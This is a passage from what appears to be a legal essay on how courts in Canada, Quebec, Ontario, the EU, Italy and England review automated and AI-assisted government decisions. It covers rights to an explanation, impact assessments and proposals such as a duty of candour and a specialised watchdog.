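If the visa applicant discovers that the department never assessed its model, she can't expect a judge to quash her refusal for that reason alone. Mabkhout quotes *Maple Lodge Farms*, a 1981 Federal Court of Appeal ruling that guidelines without the force of law can't limit a discretion given by statute or create a right to something the statute leaves to discretion. Courts have usually left the government to deal with breaches of directives internally. No Canadian court appears to have set aside a decision because a department breached this directive.

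The visa applicant may still be able to use the breach of the Directive. Under *Vavilov*, judges read a decision alongside public guidelines and the agency's past practice, so a judge could ask why an officer departed from a published commitment. Under *Baker*, a person's legitimate expectations also affect what fairness requires. If the department's website promises an explanation of the model's role with every refusal, she has good grounds to expect one, though this argument would get her only the explanation and not the visa. The government would answer that the Directive only instructs officials, so she should rely on promises the department made directly to applicants.

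The facts that breach the Directive can also make a decision unlawful under ordinary law. Suppose a licensing body's statute doesn't authorise automated decisions, and its Level III system refuses someone a licence without any official opening the file. A judge can quash the refusal for unlawful delegation without having to enforce the Directive.

A department that publishes an honest impact assessment may be easier to challenge in court than one that publishes none, as long as courts don't penalise the missing assessment itself. Suppose a department wrote that its fraud model might flag too many people from one country, promised to test for this and never did. It would be in much the same position as the Correctional Service in *Ewert*. An applicant from that country could quote the assessment in her submissions, and an officer who ignored it would leave a central argument unanswered. If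 the department had published no assessment, she would not have that admission to quote.

### Quebec and Ontario

Quebec gives people a statutory right to an explanation of some automated decisions. According to a Gouvernement du Québec guide, section 65.2 of the province's law on public bodies' documents and personal information has been in force since 22 September 2023. It applies when a public body uses personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated means. The body must tell the person this no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose the personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the principal factors and parameters behind it. The person can have incorrect information corrected and present their case to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision.

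The list of personal information may be the most useful part of the section, and a Canadian judge applying the reasonableness test wouldn't normally require it. A person who sees "no prior travel" on the list can send a copy of her stamped passport without hiring an expert or going to court. She also doesn't have to show that the mistake is relevant to an error she has already alleged, a requirement that defeats many requests for documents in judicial review.

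The main weakness of section 65.2 is the word "exclusively". If an official spends 72 seconds on each recommendation and accepts nearly all of them, the public body can say that a human made the decisions. The people affected would then have no right under the section, even though a machine might have influenced their cases as much as it would in a fully automated process. The section also doesn't apply to federal departments such as IRCC. Assisted decisions come under softer rules, including the province's principles for public bodies' responsible use of AI. The minister replaced the text of those principles in December 2025 (Gazette officielle du Québec, *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique*, 2025).

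Ontario passed the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* in 2024. Its AI provisions let the province require public bodies to disclose their use of AI, manage the risks and keep a person in charge of oversight. The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations and doesn't give individuals a right to an explanation like Quebec's. Ontario brought the Act's cybersecurity provisions into force in January 2025 but left the AI provisions for a later date of the government's choosing, and they can't help anyone challenge a decision until they take effect.

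### Explaining a credit score in Austria

The European Union regulates automated decisions mainly through its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers both companies and public bodies. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), the GDPR expanded protections in an earlier EU directive. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can pass a law allowing such decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards.

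The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers disagreed for years about how much information that required. As late as 2023, Daly wrote in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that this gave people no free-standing right to an explanation beyond high-level information about the system. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the entitlement more broadly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

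A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the Court held that the customer was entitled to a genuine explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a complex description of the algorithm is not enough on its own. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

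Under this ruling, the visa department would have to tell the applicant which facts about her counted and how they affected the result. Printing its formula wouldn't be enough. The word "actually" would also rule out a plausible explanation from a language model that had played no part in the decision. But the department would still have to find out whether its explanation was accurate, which is difficult when nobody can interpret the model.

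An explanation can satisfy the ruling without justifying the decision. If a lender explained clearly that it had marked a customer down for her postcode, the explanation would be complete even if the practice was unfair. Under *Vavilov*, a court asks whether the stated ground supports the result. The European rule therefore gives the applicant information that the reasonableness test may leave hidden, while the reasonableness test lets her challenge a bad ground once she knows about it.

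The EU's AI Act partly solves the problem of the word "solely". Article 86, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, provides a right to a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only certain high-risk systems, but it can apply even when a human made the final choice. Under a Canadian rule with the same wording, Fatemah Mehrara would have had an answer to her basic question, what the software did, without a 1,105-page affidavit.

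### The teacher sent to the wrong school

In December 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on the use of algorithms to assign teachers to schools (ruling no. 8472). It accepted that public bodies may automate their procedures, since good administration means achieving public goals with the least money and effort. But it required that people be able to find out, in terms they can understand, who designed the algorithm, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. It also held that a supplier could not use confidentiality to withhold this information, because a company that provides a tool for exercising public power accepts the openness that goes with it.

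In judicial review, a Canadian judge normally starts with the reasons for one decision. The Italian requirement applies instead to the rule inside the software, which people should be able to read before anyone applies it to them, as they can with a regulation. The requirement works best for rule-based systems. A department using a neural network could disclose who designed it, its data and its goals, but nobody could state the rule it had learned.

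For a comparative study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, experts from several legal systems, inside and outside the EU, explained how their law would resolve the same invented cases. The concluding chapter, della Cananea (2026), *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, examines two of them. In one, a statute lets an algorithm assign newly recruited teachers to schools, giving the highest-ranked their preferences first. Caio ranks near the top but gets a distant school he never chose, while lower-ranked teachers get their first choice. When the authority refuses to show him the source code, he goes to court to obtain it. He also objects that nobody published the algorithm's criteria and that no human checked the result.

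The reasonableness test might work quite well for Caio. He could show from the rankings alone that the result contradicted the rule, and the authority would probably lose if it gave no explanation. His case is unusually easy because he knows the rule, his own rank and where the others went, while the visa applicant knows none of the equivalent facts.

In the other case, an authority uses AI to reorganise a public bus service and leaves some passengers worse off. Data protection law helps less here because the main complaint is about the routes, not anyone's personal data. The courts would have to rely on their national law, including the principle of reasonableness. Della Cananea expected the legal systems might differ more on this case than on Caio's.

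The study found significant differences overall, particularly where intellectual property or a black-box model limits access, but also shared principles, including legality, due process, transparency, proportionality and human supervision. No country in the study objected to automated decisions in principle, and most preferred policy to legislation, so Canada's reliance on a directive is typical. Germany and Italy had passed rules mainly to make clear that such decisions are valid. Spain's general law on the public sector defines automated action as action without an employee's intervention.

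However, we can't infer much about who would win from shared principles. Two countries can both believe in transparency, yet one might show Caio the source code while the other withholds it as a trade secret. The answers are also experts' opinions on invented facts, so a real court ruling on a costly failure might decide differently.

### Where English judicial review falls short

English judges, like Canadian ones, usually leave the decision itself to the official. They check for an unfair procedure, a mistake about the official's legal powers, or an irrational result. In his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, the UK Supreme Court judge quoted earlier, argues that these principles are better suited to automated decisions than the court's procedures are.

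English judicial review normally has no witnesses, no expert evidence unless the court needs it, and no orders to disclose documents. A claimant has at most three months to bring a claim, unless the court extends the deadline. Sales thinks this may be far too short to gather evidence about an opaque system. He expects courts to need more expert evidence and sometimes cross-examination, and suggests they should be more willing to extend the deadline.

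Unlike Canadian law, English law imposes a duty of candour, and the duty covers even facts that hurt the authority's case. For challenges to automated decisions, Sales would apply this duty before a claim begins, because claimants need to know how the system works to show that they have an arguable case. A similar duty in Canada would largely solve the problem Mehrara faced, which was needing evidence in order to obtain evidence.

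Officials in England must also take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. Sales suggests that this could include examining the risk of bias in the system they choose. This resembles the duty in *Ewert*, but it comes from the general law rather than a prison statute, so people could rely on it in other fields. When an authority has adopted a policy for deciding applications, English courts have also sometimes given a person the right to a decision under that policy. Something like the Canadian Directive might therefore give an English claimant more protection than it gives a Canadian.

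His most useful proposal concerns the burden of proof. If there are signs of a fault affecting many people, he would require the authority to explain how its system works and what results it has produced in other cases, since the authority holds that information. In the earlier fraud example, an honest applicant from the country that the model flagged too often could never prove the pattern from her own file. Under his approach, she would need only enough evidence to raise a serious question, perhaps from a lawyer with many similar clients, and the department would then have to produce the overall figures.

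Sales is cautious about judging whole systems. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a general power to strike down policies for creating an unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because judges are poorly equipped to assess the statistics. He also worries about a ruling that opens thousands of past decisions to challenge at once, and suggests orders that give the authority time to fix a system that generally works. That is practical, but people the authority has already refused would need a way to have their cases reopened in the meantime.

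He is more lenient about reasons than *Vavilov* is. English courts resist explanations invented after someone sues, but he thinks they should in principle be more open to later reasons from automated systems, which may have difficulty producing reasons at the time of the decision. He would still have judges examine later reasons carefully, especially when the responsible official can't explain the output. This leniency seems risky for language models. A model can write a convincing defence of any refusal within seconds after someone sues, and the *Vavilov* rule prevents the department from relying on that defence.

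By the time of the lecture, Parliament had already moved in the other direction by passing a 2025 Act that relaxed the UK's rules. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act replaced a general ban on significant, wholly automated decisions with a more permissive approach based on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, three months after Sales spoke, while the EU kept its ban.

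### Would a different test work better?

Correctness review would remove one serious weakness of the reasonableness test, because the judge answers the question herself. If a model refuses someone because of her nationality but generates plausible reasons for the refusal, the judge doesn't have to accept them. And if a model applies the same wrong reading of a statute to every file, one ruling would settle the statute's meaning for all of them.

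But most of the disputes in earlier sections were about facts or discretion. A judge is no better placed than a visa officer to decide whether a student will leave Canada after her degree, and Parliament gave that decision to the officer. Forty-four judges also couldn't decide 33,000 immigration cases a year from scratch. A statutory right of appeal wouldn't help much, because it brings correctness review only for questions of law.

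Sales mentions that courts could review decisions more strictly the more opaque the system is. That would give departments a good reason to buy models that people can understand. But the parties would spend their hearings arguing over how opaque a model was, and *Vavilov* was meant to end long arguments about the standard of review. Opacity is also an unreliable guide to whether a decision needs close attention, since the visa scorecard is completely readable but still fails to justify refusing the applicant.

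A stronger fairness right to an explanation would be easier to introduce. Judges already decide what fairness requires under *Baker*, so they could develop this right case by case, starting with people who have the most to lose. The refugee in *Ali* won the right to know how the government had matched his photograph. A court could apply the same reasoning to a fraud score and require the department to tell the applicant about it before refusing her, so that she could send her bank records while they might still affect the decision.

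This right would do less about hidden influence. A department could provide a wrong attribution, or a generated explanation that omitted the factor that mattered, without the applicant or the officer knowing. The right should therefore cover information that someone can check, such as the facts the model used and its output, as well as an account of why it produced that output. Even an accurate explanation of one refusal wouldn't show the applicant that the model treats everyone from her country differently.

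Checks before deployment can reveal that kind of pattern. A department has the data to test its fraud model on 10,000 files, and can find the higher error rate for one country before it refuses anyone. But testing can't establish whether a particular flagged applicant is honest, and a model may perform worse as applicants or its software change. Canada's current system also relies on departments to assess themselves. The outside experts become involved only at Level II, and the department chooses them.

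A statute could give these checks legal force without requiring judges to do statistics. Parliament could bar departments from using a system to help refuse applicants unless they have published a current assessment and test results for it. An applicant would then only need to look for these documents on a government website, and a judge could quash the refusal if they were missing. Departments might publish assessments that met the formal requirements but revealed little, so the statute would also need a duty like the one in *Ewert* to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate. The Supreme Court has shown that it can enforce such a duty without deciding exactly how accurate a tool has to be.

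### How Daly divides the work

Daly examines legislation, policy and judicial review as ways of holding automated government to account, and finds important limits in each. Legislation can bind everyone, but it changes slowly, so a detailed code might impose duties that made sense for one generation of software and obstruct the next. Statutes that authorise automated decisions, like the Canadian immigration provision, deal with unlawful delegation but don't change the other requirements of administrative law.

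Policy can change faster, and the Directive has changed since he wrote in 2023. For example, it no longer covers only services to people outside government. His deeper objections remain. Nobody can enforce the Directive in court, and one general text has to cover very different technologies and departments. He also doubts that its impact levels measure what matters. His example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim welfare debts from people, many of whom owed nothing. Because a government can cancel a debt, the Directive might have rated the scheme's decisions as reversible and therefore low-impact, which the people who received the demands would probably have disputed.

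Judicial review can be enforced, and Daly cites *Barre*, the facial recognition case, as an example of it working well. But courts review only decisions that someone challenges, which leaves out uncontested approvals. They also rarely review an agency's choice of whom to investigate, even if a biased model made it. And the record won't show whether years of automatic approvals have led officers to distrust the files that remain. Remedies can also be weak. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set students' grades, Daly thinks a court could have done little more than declare it unlawful. Quashing a grade would have left the student with no grade, and a judge was unlikely to order a university to admit her.

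Mabkhout therefore considers a specialised watchdog, which could inspect a system without waiting for a complaint and look at approvals as well as refusals. It would need real powers, however. Quebec's ombudsman, the Protecteur du citoyen, can already investigate public bodies on its own initiative and has examined how they apply their directives, but Mabkhout notes that it can only make recommendations.

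Sales once discussed a similar idea, an expert commission to which courts could refer cases that might involve a fault in a whole system. A commission with access to the department's model could run the student's file through it 100 times, change only her nationality, run it another 100 times, and report both sets of results to the judge.
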